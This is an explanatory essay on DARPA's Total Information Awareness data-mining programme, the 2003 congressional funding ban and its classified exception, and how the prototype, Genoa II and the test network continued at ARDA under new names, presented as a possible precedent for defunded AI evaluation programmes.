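# Total Information Awareness and "Basketball" as a precedent for AI evaluation programmes that lose their funding

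## What Total Information Awareness was and how Congress moved against it

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a United States Department of Defense research programme that aimed to detect terrorist plots by searching very large amounts of data for traces of their preparation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, started it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and ran it through a new unit, the Information Awareness Office. Critics saw it as a threat to ordinary Americans' privacy. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding and had the office closed. Parts of the work continued. An intelligence research sponsor at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping agency, took over the prototype system, which was then called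 "Basketball".

Governments now run or pay for programmes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and a legislature that dislikes such a programme can cut off its money. No legislature is known to have tried this by December 2026, so there is no direct experience to show whether the work would stop or carry on elsewhere under another name. TIA is an unusually well-documented case from another field, and any lesson it holds for AI rests on comparison.

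### What a search would have looked like

TIA began with John Poindexter, a retired rear admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, whose part in the Iran-Contra scandal later counted against the programme. In 2001 he was working on early-warning systems for a DARPA contractor. The 11 September hijackers had crossed borders, bought tickets by credit card, made phone calls and taken flying lessons, so records of their preparations existed, but nobody had put them together. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*, Poindexter took a proposal titled "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" to DARPA's director on 15 October 2001. The director offered to fund it if Poindexter returned to government to run it. The Information Awareness Office opened under Poindexter in January 2002. He had first wanted the programme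 classified, but that plan changed, partly because a public programme could draw in more ideas.

DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gives the fullest public description of the method. A "red team" of experienced analysts, playing the attackers, would invent a plausible attack and work out what its planners would have to do beforehand. The planners might fly to the target city to scout it, pay for specialised training, buy bomb materials, and telephone one another. An airline, a school, a shop and a phone company would each hold a record of one of these acts. The red team would combine the acts into a single pattern, and a search tool would look for people whose records fitted it in whatever databases the law allowed an agency to use.

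Suppose the search finds two men who flew to the same city in the same month and keep ringing the same number abroad, and one of them has since bought a large quantity of fertiliser. No single record would interest anyone, but together they give an analyst somewhere to start. Analysts from several agencies would then use a shared online workspace to add what their own intelligence files held on the two men, discard false leads and write down competing explanations. Other teams would estimate what might happen next if each explanation were true and prepare options for a decision-maker. DARPA stressed that the search would start from predicted preparations for an attack, rather than look for anything unusual.

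The weakness of such a method is that many innocent people may fit the pattern by accident. To study this, DARPA had contractors build an artificial world of about 10 million imaginary people who travelled, shopped and phoned each other, and then had red teams hide simulated plots among the billions of transactions. If one innocent person in 10,000 matched a given pattern, a search of that population would return 1,000 innocent people along with a few plotters. In May 2003 DARPA had no results to report from these tests, and it conceded that if the software could not pick out terrorists even in simulated data, there was no reason to continue.

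Shane Harris, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, told Time that nobody before Poindexter had proposed looking for suspicious patterns in data that private companies held. That proposal caused most of the alarm, though it was the least developed part of TIA. According to DARPA, the research on private transaction records used invented data or data that intelligence agencies already lawfully held.

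### The parts of the programme

People used the name TIA both for one project, which joined tools from many sources into a single prototype system, and for everything the Information Awareness Office managed, so early budget figures counted different things. A Pentagon official quoted $10 million to the press, while a privacy group arrived at $112 million. *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 Congressional Research Service analysis for members of Congress, put the single project at $10 million for that fiscal year and the office's whole portfolio of 16 research efforts at $137.5 million.

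Four parts matter for what came later.

The prototype system was the narrow project, which supplied the architecture that the other tools would plug into. DARPA planned to spend about $54 million on it over three years and have a full version ready by 2007.

**Genoa II** developed tools meant to help teams of analysts and policy makers in different organisations build arguments from evidence, compare hypotheses, generate scenarios and explain their reasoning to decision-makers. Eleven contractor teams worked on it, and its 2003 budget was $10.5 million, slightly more than the prototype's.

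The privacy-protection research, part of a database project called Genisys, had $3.9 million in funding. Its contractor, the Palo Alto Research Center, was studying a "privacy appliance," a tamper-resistant device that would sit on top of a database and be controlled by an oversight body. The device would remove names before analysis, release more detail only when the evidence and the proper authority justified it, and keep a permanent log of every user's actions.

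TIA came closest to real use on its test network, which Poindexter's office set up in February 2002 as a closed channel on one of the Pentagon's classified networks. Agencies joined by installing "nodes", desktop computers in their own offices, with the main node at the Army's intelligence command in Virginia. They could try a new tool on the network in a few months, whereas getting one approved inside an intelligence agency could take one or two years. By May 2003 nine agencies and commands, including the NSA and the CIA, had agreed to take part. Government Executive reported that the number of users rose from seven to 250 in the network's first year, and that by August 2003 it had 23 nodes and 320 users.

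These users worked with real intelligence. Pentagon investigators, for example, fed interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay into link-analysis software, which maps connections between people, and used the results in later interrogations. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Army site also handled data about Americans that intelligence agencies could access under existing law.

It is hard to judge how well the tools worked. DARPA called the early results very impressive but kept the details classified. But two former officials told Government Executive that TIA tools crashed under the volume of the agency's data in the NSA's own trials. By the summer of 2003, the network clearly had users inside the intelligence agencies who wanted it to continue.

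### How Congress stops a programme through money

An American agency may spend only what Congress has provided by law, normally in two steps. An **authorisation** approves an activity and often caps its cost. An **appropriation** supplies the money, usually for a single fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

The Congressional Research Service explained that Congress authorises and appropriates defence research by account, and that DARPA's money is part of a large account for research across the Pentagon. Neither step need mention a particular research project, and the laws that funded TIA in fiscal 2003 did not mention it. Committees put their wishes about single projects in the reports they write alongside a bill, and the Research Service described those reports as binding.

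Congress can put pressure on a programme by shrinking the account that funds it, but the agency may then protect the programme and cut something else. A **funding ban** is more precise. It is a clause in a spending law that bars spending on a named purpose, typically by stating that none of the funds "may be obligated" for it. To obligate money is to commit it, usually by signing a contract. An **exception** sets out what the ban does not cover. A **successor clause** extends the ban to later programmes that continue the old one under another name or agency.

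Secret programmes complicate this, because Congress has to fund them without describing them in public. It puts the details in a **classified annex**, a secret document that accompanies the law. One section of U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 7*, a law of February 2003, adds money to a list of defence accounts, including $416.3 million for Pentagon-wide research, to carry out what Congress intended "as expressed in the Classified Annex". The amount and the account are public, but only people with clearance can read what the money was for. Under the next section, all intelligence money in the act counts as specifically authorised, which completes the authorisation step for every secret programme at once.

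### From the first headlines to the September 2003 cut

The section after that, number 111, was Congress's first move against TIA.

The programme had never been secret, and technology journalists had covered it during 2002 without much effect. Late that year the national press took it up. The *New York Times* columnist William Safire called it a "super-snoop's dream", a phrase the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) repeated in its own report, and reminded readers that Poindexter was running it. The Secretary of Defense barred Poindexter from speaking in public. Pentagon officials made matters worse by discussing who would get the finished system. One under secretary told reporters that, if the system proved useful, it would go to law enforcement as well as the intelligence agencies, and an assistant secretary testified in March 2003 that he expected civilian police agencies to operate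 it.

On 23 January 2003 the Senate took up an amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, whose text appears in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003). It became section 111 of the law that took effect on 20 February. Section 111 would end funding for TIA research after 90 days (the amendment had allowed 60) unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence jointly reported on the programme's spending, schedule, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy. Funding would also continue if the President certified both that a report in that time was not practicable and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

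The limits on deploying TIA were stricter. Once any component was ready, no agency could deploy it or transfer it to another agency until Congress had passed a law that specifically authorised and funded the step. The section exempted deployment for lawful military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work wholly against people who were not "United States persons". Its broad successor clause also covered programmes that moved from the Pentagon to any other part of the government.

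This first law required a report but set no standard that the report had to meet. Research continued in the meantime, and by March DARPA had already obligated $7.4 million of the year's $10 million for the prototype. Later accounts made the law sound harsher than it was. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), for instance, described it as stopping all funding until the Pentagon could prove that TIA did not violate privacy rights.

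DARPA released the report on 20 May 2003, within the deadline, and changed the programme's name in it. In a footnote, DARPA said that "Total Information Awareness" had led some people to think the system would compile dossiers on US citizens, and that "Terrorism Information Awareness" would make its real purpose clear. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General later said DARPA had changed the name to ease public concern. Nextgov's *TIA report addresses privacy concerns* (2003) noted the change in its second headline, and ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003) mocked it the same day.

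Retellings often confuse this change of name with the later one. "Terrorism Information Awareness" was a public name, announced to Congress four months before the cut and used in the ban itself. The prototype became "Basketball" after the cut, when it had a new sponsor, and DARPA's critics did not learn of that name at the time. Only the second name could have helped keep people from noticing that the work continued.

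In July 2003, the House and Senate each restricted the programme in their defence spending bills for fiscal 2004. The House text, in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) for 8 July, limited deployment. The Senate text, in the Congressional Record for 14 July, went further and barred all research and development on the programme, at DARPA or anywhere else in the government. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the White House budget office asked the Senate to remove the research ban, arguing that the ban would deny the country a potentially important tool against terrorism.

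In late July, the *New York Times* revealed that Poindexter's office was studying a futures market in which terrorism analysts could bet on likely attacks. The idea had support among economists because such markets forecast prices and some elections fairly well, but it was indefensible coming from this office. DARPA dropped the project, and less than two weeks later the Pentagon forced Poindexter to resign. Wyden said afterwards that the affair gave him another reason to keep pressing for an end to the programme.

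In September 2003 a conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill, sided with the Senate on ending TIA. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, barred spending on TIA and any successor. In the accompanying statement, the conferees directed the Information Awareness Office to close immediately but allowed a few of its projects, on subjects such as disease detection and speech recognition, to stay at DARPA. The House passed the bill on 24 September, the Senate passed it the next day by 95 votes to 0, and the law is dated 30 September.

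"The lights are out," Wyden told Government Executive for *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, but the article also reported that intelligence agencies could keep using the analysis tools for foreign counterterrorism work. *Congress Kills TIA Program* (Mark, 2003) reported the same exception a few days later. Anyone who read the news closely could therefore know about the exception, but the public could not read the classified annex that described the excepted programme.

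In December 2003, after the programme had ended at DARPA, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General gave TIA's critics partial support. It found no violation of privacy policy, but it did find that DARPA had never carried out a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of what a system will do with personal data, and that none of the three main contracts for the system's architecture required any work on privacy. Senior oversight had been thin until Congress and the public began asking questions, and the Pentagon's internal oversight board for TIA first met in February 2003. DARPA answered that the law did not require an assessment and that its research used only lawful intelligence or synthetic data. Both points were true, but they concerned the research, and the critics were worried about the system it would produce.

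### Three things that can follow a cut

There are three possible explanations when a legislature cuts off a programme and similar work later appears elsewhere. People tend to conclude that the agency defied the law, which is only one of them.

**Authorised continuation** is work that goes on under an exception the legislature wrote, after the programme has lost its original office or some of its uses.

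**Evasion** means continuing work that a ban covers. An agency might rename the programme, move it to another office that the ban also covers, or fund it from an account that nobody thinks to check.

**Open replacement** happens when a different body publicly takes over the work of a closed programme. A university, a company, a state government or another federal agency might do this with its own money and in its own name.

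To tell which of these has happened, one has to compare the work that continued with the wording of the ban and its exception, which for TIA is in section 8131 of the September 2003 law. A new name or secrecy is not enough evidence. Work under a codename in a classified budget is still authorised if the exception covers it, and an agency can openly evade a ban by renaming a programme when the ban also covers its successors.

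## What the 2003 law prohibited and what it allowed

Section 8131 of the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004 has fewer than 200 words. Subsection (a) contains the funding ban and its exception, subsection (b) limits how agencies may use work allowed under the exception, and subsection (c) defines the programme the ban covers.

### The ban

The ban covered funds "in this or any other Act", according to the text printed in the Congressional Record with the conference report. Agencies often hold money from several laws at once, so a ban limited to one act would have let the Pentagon pay for TIA from another, such as an emergency war budget. The ban also applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so officials could not rely on an older, more general power to spend.

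Section 8131 barred agencies from obligating money for TIA, which means committing it, for example by signing a contract. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress used stronger wording to bar aid to North Korea, for which no money could be "obligated or expended". Agencies expend money when they pay it out, often months after signing the contract. As worded, section 8131 therefore stopped DARPA from making new commitments but let it pay for work it had already ordered.

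Subsection (c) applies the ban to the programme under both of its public names, so the renaming of May 2003 did not exempt it. The ban also covers "any successor program", whether DARPA or another part of the federal government funds it, and the "individual components" that DARPA developed.

Suppose that in October 2003 DARPA had tried to evade the law by renaming the prototype and handing it to an Army laboratory, which paid for it from the Army's research budget. The law would still have prohibited the funding, because the prototype would have remained a successor to TIA and the Army is part of the federal government. If the Army had taken only one search tool, the ban would still have applied, because the tool would have counted as a component.

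Congress did not specify in the definition how closely a later programme had to resemble TIA to count as its successor. A project with the same contractors, software and users surely would, but a new search tool built by other engineers for the same purpose might not. The meaning of "component" was also unclear, because "TIA" could refer to the prototype alone or to the whole portfolio of Poindexter's office.

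Two general rules in the act reinforced the ban. Section 8005 let the Secretary of Defense move up to $2.1 billion between accounts during the year, but never for an item Congress had denied. Section 8064 cut off the salary of any Pentagon official who, without Congress's express permission, moved a programme's budget or management to an agency the act did not finance. Section 8064 did little to prevent a move into intelligence, because the act also financed the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

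### The exception

The second half of subsection (a) exempts "the program hereby authorized for Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". With the words "hereby authorized", Congress also approved that programme in the same sentence that cut off TIA's funding.

The excepted programme had to match a description in the classified annex, draw its money from the National Foreign Intelligence Program (the combined budget of the national intelligence agencies), and serve counterterrorism foreign intelligence. DARPA therefore could not fund a piece of software as part of TIA, but the same software could legally be funded from the intelligence budget if it moved into the excepted programme. Renaming a project did not exempt it from the ban.

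"Processing, analysis, and collaboration" is a fair summary of what Genoa II and the prototype that became Basketball were for. Whether the prototype fell within the exception depends partly on the secret annex.

One plausible explanation for the exception is that the conferees wanted parts of TIA to continue inside the intelligence agencies. The ban covered only TIA, its components and its successors, so no other programme would have needed an exemption.

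On the other account, the conferees were protecting similar research that the intelligence agencies already had, in case someone later called it a successor to TIA. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported on one such programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, in *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003). The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), the intelligence research body that took over the TIA prototype, sponsored the programme and had run it quietly while the controversy over TIA grew.

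The newsletter also quoted Daniel Inouye, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, on the classified data-mining programmes that survived the cut. In a remark consistent with either account, Inouye said on 25 September 2003 that "the conferees have agreed to allow this effort to continue" and that the programmes had the intelligence budget's usual safeguards for the civil liberties of US citizens.

The first account is more likely, because "hereby authorized" would be an odd way to protect a programme that already had approval and money. The wording also fits section 111, which had required a law to authorise and fund any transfer of a finished component. Section 8131 authorises a programme and contains the words "funds are expressly provided" for it. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor who has worked in the intelligence agencies and for a Senate committee, read the clause the same way in *Classified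 Legislation* (2016), describing the excepted programme as a replacement for TIA.

### Limits on using the tools

Subsection (b) barred agencies from spending the excepted programme's money on "deployment or implementation" of the tools, except in lawful military operations outside the United States and in lawful foreign intelligence activities "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens".

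Because the two conditions in that phrase are joined by "or", meeting either one is enough. For example, an analyst in Virginia could use one of the tools to trace the contacts of a foreign student in Texas. Subsection (b) allows this, although all of it happens inside the United States, because the target is not a citizen. If the analyst then adds the student's American flatmate to the search, the work is neither wholly overseas nor wholly against non-citizens, and the money can no longer be used for it. An operation entirely in Germany could include an American living there, provided that other laws allowed it.

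The word "citizens" also narrowed the protection. Section 111 had referred to "United States persons", which in intelligence law normally includes permanent residents as well as citizens. Section 8131 treated permanent residents as non-citizens.

Subsection (b) did not limit research, so an agency could develop and test the tools without meeting either condition. Congress did not define where testing ended and deployment began, a distinction that was already unclear on TIA's test network. Section 8131 also did not require anyone to certify that a particular use met the conditions.

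Other laws still applied to the excepted work. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003), a separate law, included a standard provision that approving money does not authorise intelligence activity that would otherwise be illegal. The exception allowed agencies to pay for tools but gave them no new right to collect data.

### The conferees' statement

The order to close the Information Awareness Office at once comes from the conferees' explanatory statement, not from section 8131. In that statement, which the Congressional Record printed alongside the text, the conferees wrote that they were "concerned about the activities" of the office.

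They then listed the only projects from the office that DARPA could keep:

- Bio-Event Advanced Leading Indicator Recognition Technology, which dealt with early signs of disease outbreaks
- Rapid Analytic Wargaming
- Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment
- Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages, including two projects called Babylon and Symphony

The conferees found that these were not components of TIA "for the purposes of section 8131". That partly settles what "component" meant, because nobody would have needed to clear a war-gaming project if the word had covered only the parts of the prototype. The conferees seem to have treated the office's whole portfolio as suspect unless they said otherwise. Genoa II and the research on privacy protection are not on the list, so DARPA had to give up both.

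The conferees ended the statement's discussion of TIA by writing that their agreement "does not restrict" the National Foreign Intelligence Program (the intelligence budget) from using such tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence. The law was stricter. Section 8131 excepted one programme, which the annex described, and subsection (b) restricted where and against whom agencies could deploy that programme's tools. The law prevails where the two differ, but an official who read only the statement could have believed that the intelligence agencies faced no limits.

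### What the House had proposed

Section 8124 of the House bill, as printed in the Congressional Record for 8 July 2003, would have let DARPA continue its research on TIA. It would have kept section 111's rule that no agency could deploy or transfer a finished component until Congress had specifically authorised and funded the deployment or transfer.

The Secretary of Defense would also have had to notify Congress and describe in detail each component, how the agency meant to use it and what data it would draw on. The House exempted the same military and foreign intelligence uses that subsection (b) later did, in nearly the same words.

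Those exceptions covered deployment but did not mention transfers. Handing a finished component to an intelligence agency would therefore arguably have required notice to Congress and a new law, even if the agency wanted to use it abroad. But the proposal also had a gap, because an agency could have moved an unfinished prototype for further research before the limits took effect.

The conferees combined the Senate's ban on research with the House's exceptions. The final law was much harsher on DARPA than the House bill, but it dropped the House's requirements that Congress receive a description of each component and its data before a transfer and vote on each transfer. It replaced the votes with a description in the classified annex.

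### How a secret document gets legal force

Both houses of Congress must pass the same text and present it to the President before it can become law. A classified annex does not go through that process as part of the bill, so it has no legal force by itself. Congress can give it some legal force by referring to it in the public text. In Rudesill's words, a reader of such a reference learns that "the law is in there", in a document locked in a safe.

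Congress often gives classified documents legal force. Rudesill counted 124 provisions in 68 public laws over 36 years that one could reasonably read as doing so. These provisions vary in strength. The defence appropriations acts for 1991 to 1995 incorporated their whole annexes. Other laws use an annex only for particular amounts of money or particular programmes, and Rudesill cites the TIA exception as one example. As of 2016, no annex had been published, even with parts blacked out. Members of Congress could read the annexes in a secure room, but few did.

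The 2004 defence act referred to its annex in four places but did not incorporate it as a whole. Section 8082 required a classified quarterly report on unnamed matters, section 8091 allowed contracts for projects that the annex described, and section 8117 moved $56.2 million to carry out what Congress intended in the annex. Section 8131 used the annex to mark the boundary between the ban and the exception, so a Pentagon lawyer would have had to read the annex to know whether a contract was legal.

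President George W. Bush disputed that the annex could bind anyone. In *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Bush (2003) wrote that the annex "accompanies but is not incorporated as a part of the Act" and therefore could not be law. He said the executive branch would treat the act's four references to the annex as "advisory in effect", and he discouraged Congress from trying to "enact secret law". A signing statement does not change an act, but it tells federal agencies how the President expects them to apply it.

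This reading left the ban and the limits on deployment intact, because both were in the public text, but it loosened the exception. If the annex was only advice, so were any limits it placed on the excepted programme. An agency could argue that it only had to satisfy the public text, and that any processing, analysis or collaboration tool qualified if it served counterterrorism and was funded from the intelligence budget. One could also argue that an exception for a programme "as described" in a document without legal force excepts nothing, but an administration that wanted the tools had no reason to read the law that way.

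Congress had firmer wording available than "as described in". Section 102 of the U.S. Congress intelligence act of December 2003 provides that the authorised amounts "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations", a secret table of budgets and staff numbers. Section 106 makes every reporting requirement in that act's annex "a requirement in law". President Bush (2003) nevertheless made the same objection in *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004*, calling section 106 a way of "enacting secret laws".

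The disagreement continued after the Bush administration. In 2015 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which publishes Secrecy News, argued that the annexes to intelligence acts do have the force of law. It quoted the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1977 statement that its classified report would "have the force of a Senate authorization bill". Robert Litt, then the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in to disagree, according to Secrecy News' *ODNI*.

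The two sides were closer than this suggests. Rudesill reports that the intelligence agencies' top lawyer accepted the legal status of the secret budget table because the public law expressly adopts it. The dispute is over written directions in an annex, such as the description of the programme excepted by section 8131.

### How long the ban lasted

A clause in an annual spending law normally expires with the fiscal year unless Congress shows that it should last longer, usually with the word "hereafter". Section 8131 has no such word. Its phrase "this or any other Act" refers to laws already providing money, although it sounds permanent. Section 8062 of the same act, on help for naval shipyards, covers funds "in this or any other Act or hereafter in any other Act". The second half of that phrase would be unnecessary if the first half already covered future laws.

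On the natural reading, the ban continued past 30 September 2004, because it applied to the 2004 money for as long as an agency could commit it. Agencies can usually commit research money for two years, and the Pentagon-wide research account for 2004 stayed open until September 2005. The limits in subsection (b) would likewise have applied to any of the excepted programme's money that was still available. Some intelligence research money did remain available until September 2005, including $26.1 million that the 2004 act set aside for an "Advanced Research and Development Committee". That name is very close to ARDA's, although the act does not identify the committee as ARDA.

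Congress did not renew the ban for new money. The *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2005* (2004), which became law on 5 August 2004, contains no equivalent clause on TIA among its general provisions. Its own section 8131 is an unrelated $350 million cut to research. The act did make several other one-year rules permanent. For example, the act for fiscal year 2004 exempted fish and seafood from a restriction on military purchases "during the current fiscal year", and the 2005 act changed this to "hereafter". Congress could have made the TIA ban permanent in the same way.

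Two sections of the 2005 act are indirectly relevant. Section 9005 barred the use of that act's extra war funding for any programme that Congress had denied in its 2004 or 2005 defence appropriations. That would have covered TIA, but the bar did not apply to the rest of the act's money. Section 8124 barred agencies from integrating foreign intelligence unless they had collected it lawfully, and required them to handle information about Americans under existing constitutional protections and rules. It did not mention TIA or limit where an agency could use a tool. Bush (2004), in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2005*, wrote that the executive branch would interpret section 8124 in line with his authority as Commander in Chief, including over intelligence operations.

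From October 2004, DARPA had new money that the TIA ban did not cover, although reviving such an unpopular programme would have been politically difficult. The lapse mattered more for the tools exempted from the ban, because the same section had limited their deployment. Later classified annexes may have repeated those limits. Under the public text of the 2005 act, an intelligence agency could deploy the tools with new money, subject only to the general rules on information about Americans.

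## How the work moved to new sponsors and new names

Less than five months after Congress cut off TIA, the Associated Press reported that parts of it had survived and that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) cited congressional, federal and research officials. Congressional officials would not say which projects had moved.

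The journalist Shane Harris reported much of the rest two years later. His February 2006 article in National Journal (2006) described two projects that had moved to ARDA and gave their new names. His second article, in Government Executive that June, followed the test network. Harris had contractors' e-mails, public contract records and official documents about the network. He also relied on officials who would not give their names because, they said, the programmes' identities were classified. Some of his claims rest on the documents and others only on these officials.

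### ARDA, the new sponsor

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, founded ARDA in 1998, when some experts worried that the NSA was falling behind private companies in information technology. Like DARPA, ARDA paid companies and universities for research too speculative for private investors, but it was much smaller, with eight technologists to DARPA's 240 employees. Sniffen found that ARDA had a website but was not listed in the US Government Manual, the official guide to federal bodies. Its secret budget was part of the National Foreign Intelligence Program, from which section 8131 required the excepted programme to be funded.

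ARDA had its offices inside NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and depended on the NSA for administrative support, but it worked for all the intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. Saying that TIA "moved to the NSA" is therefore a simplification. Harris wrote in February that ARDA built technology primarily for the NSA, but in June he called it the NSA's main research unit. A research sponsor at Fort Meade could take over a prototype without the NSA ever using it on intercepted phone calls.

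ARDA already knew the work well. In September 2002 it had awarded $64 million in contracts, spread over three and a half years, for its own data-mining programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. At least six of the winning companies and universities also worked for Poindexter. Tom Armour, who managed Genoa II, said that staff at the two offices had regularly discussed their projects. This overlap made the work easier to transfer, but it also makes it harder to tell how much was transferred. A contractor doing this kind of research for ARDA in 2004 might have been continuing TIA or working on an ARDA contract it had held since 2002.

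In 2006 ARDA left the NSA for the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, and was renamed the Disruptive Technology Office. In December 2007 that office became part of the new Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The e-mails and contract records that Harris quoted stop well before then, so they cannot show how much of the TIA work IARPA inherited.

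### The prototype becomes Basketball

The contract for the prototype system is public because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the Pentagon for its records. EPIC's *Approved Contractors for BAA-02-08* lists an award of $19.3 million, dated 13 December 2002, to Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm in Arlington, Virginia. Brian Sharkey, an executive at the firm, had worked with Poindexter on early-warning systems, and the two men took the idea for TIA to the Pentagon after the 11 September attacks.

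When Congress ended TIA, Sharkey e-mailed Hicks's subcontractors. He wrote that the decision had left everyone uncertain about the future, but that a new sponsor would let them "continue much of our previous work". They would call the new effort "Basketball", a name he apparently did not explain. Another Hicks employee, Marc Swedenburg, reminded staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

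These e-mails are the strongest evidence that the work continued, because they come from the firm that was building the prototype. However, Sharkey promised only "much of" the work, and the passages that Harris quoted do not name the sponsor. Unnamed sources told Harris that the sponsor was ARDA.

A public document supports the e-mails. The Pentagon's list of "cooperative agreements and other transactions" for fiscal 2004 shows that Basketball was being tested at a research centre run jointly by ARDA and SAIC, a large defence contractor that owned Hicks & Associates. The list describes Basketball as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would give early warning and support decisions. Harris found identical wording in the 2002 contract documents for the TIA prototype. Together with the e-mails, this match leaves little doubt that Basketball was the TIA prototype under a new sponsor,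 though it would prove little by itself because contractors often reuse stock phrases.

Harris did not need a leak to find this document. From its title, it appears to be one of the reports the Pentagon must send each year to the House and Senate armed services committees. The next year's edition, *Annual Report on Cooperative Agreements and Other Transactions Entered into During FY2005* (Department of Defense, 2006), gives each agreement a page with its title, technical aims, contractor and cost, and includes NSA agreements. If the 2004 edition followed the same format, anyone could have read the entry on Basketball, but only someone who knew the wording of the 2002 contract would have recognised it.

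According to Harris, the 2004 list shows that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004. He could not establish whether work was continuing in February 2006.

It is also unclear how much ARDA spent. The $19.3 million often cited for Basketball is what DARPA awarded in 2002, before the transfer. National Journal reported that funding for the key projects "remained intact, often under the same contracts", but gave no figures for ARDA's spending. Some contractors did lose money. Cycorp, a Texas company, had a $9.9 million contract to build a "Terrorism Knowledge Base" for TIA. Its president, Doug Lenat, told Sniffen that the closure of Poindexter's office had left the company with a seven-figure budget shortfall.

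### Genoa II becomes Topsail

Harris based the claim that Genoa II became Topsail on intelligence sources and another match in wording. The new name did little to hide the connection, since a genoa and a topsail are both sails and Poindexter was known for naming things after his hobby.

There is good public evidence that Topsail existed. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, managed its contracts. An award notice reprinted in SAM Daily's *Next Generation Collaborative Infrastructure* (2005) shows that the laboratory gave SAIC a $3,744,744 contract on 23 September 2005. The notice does not name the programme, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SAIC to help Air Force improve technology for intelligence analysis* (2005), in which a manager at the laboratory described the contract, links it to Topsail. That article appeared on 17 October, which explains why Harris and later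 writers date the award to October.

SAIC was to build a shared software environment for intelligence analysts over three years. Software agents, which are small programs, would exchange information between analysts' files and alert users when something needed updating. According to the magazine, Topsail was meant to provide decision aids for "teams of intelligence analysts and policy personnel", to help them anticipate and prevent terrorist threats. Harris found almost the same sentence in Genoa II's contracts, in speeches by its former managers and in Pentagon budget papers.

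The contract records also suggest that a programme's new sponsor can send its money through a contracting office already familiar with the work and the companies. DARPA paid for TIA but often left military laboratories to handle the contracts. EPIC's list shows that the Air Force laboratory in Rome handled several of them, and that SAIC won a $4.6 million TIA contract in February 2003 for software to help people reason together about evidence. By 2005, the laboratory was buying similar work from SAIC for Topsail.

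The 2005 award, however, was a new contract, not an old one that ARDA had taken over. It was worth about $1.25 million a year, much less than Genoa II's 2003 budget of $10.5 million. Topsail may have had other contracts, so the difference does not measure how far the work had shrunk.

Genoa II, renamed Topsail, continued for a little over two years after the 2003 cut. In February 2006, less than five months after SAIC won its three-year contract, a spokesman for the laboratory told National Journal that the programme was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds".

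### The test network becomes RDEC

The test network outlasted Topsail. According to Government Executive, ARDA took it over in late 2003 and kept up the demanding schedule of experiments, which were still named after winds, as under Poindexter. The network became the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration (RDEC). Official documents that Harris consulted show that the NSA had at least 15 nodes on it by December 2004. All the agencies together had 23 in August 2003, shortly before the cut. A former official thought that the NSA had considerably more than 15 by mid-2006.

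Lewis Shepherd, a serving official who ran a research group at the Defense Intelligence Agency, also talked about RDEC on the record. He called the network the most successful attempt to get analysts from different agencies working together on counterterrorism. He said they could repeatedly run the same keyword search across many streams of data and try new tools on sources those tools had never been able to reach. His agency was one of the network's largest users, so he had an interest in praising it, but his account leaves no doubt that it was still running in 2006.

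Other pieces of TIA moved too, and their new names, if they had any, were not made public. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told Sniffen that the surviving work included some of the 18 projects on "evidence extraction and link discovery", which were among the most controversial parts of TIA. This software searches scattered records for connections between people, places and events, and is meant to identify which ones matter. David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts developed his version on databases of physics papers and films, and used it to predict whether a film would take more than $2 million on its opening weekend. Poindexter's staff liked this work because its data, like counterterrorism data, linked people and organisations through events. Jensen acknowledged that such methods can produce many false positives.

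Harris wrote in February 2006 that the names were changed "apparently" to conceal the projects, and in June he said more firmly that the network's new name was meant to erase any connection to its past. He did not cite a document that gives this reason. Swedenburg's e-mail is consistent with concealment, but also with caution, because Congress had terminated TIA and a contractor that kept using the name might have seemed to be ignoring the law. Either way, the new names made the work harder to trace. Until Harris published them, someone searching contract records for "TIA" or "Genoa II" would probably have concluded that both had ended.

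### The loss of the privacy tools and audit trails

ARDA did not take over TIA's privacy research. In February 2006, Harris wrote only that the prototype's privacy technologies might have been dropped or scaled back. By June, he reported that ARDA had discontinued the multimillion-dollar privacy effort and abandoned the audit trails, which would have kept a permanent record of any misuse.

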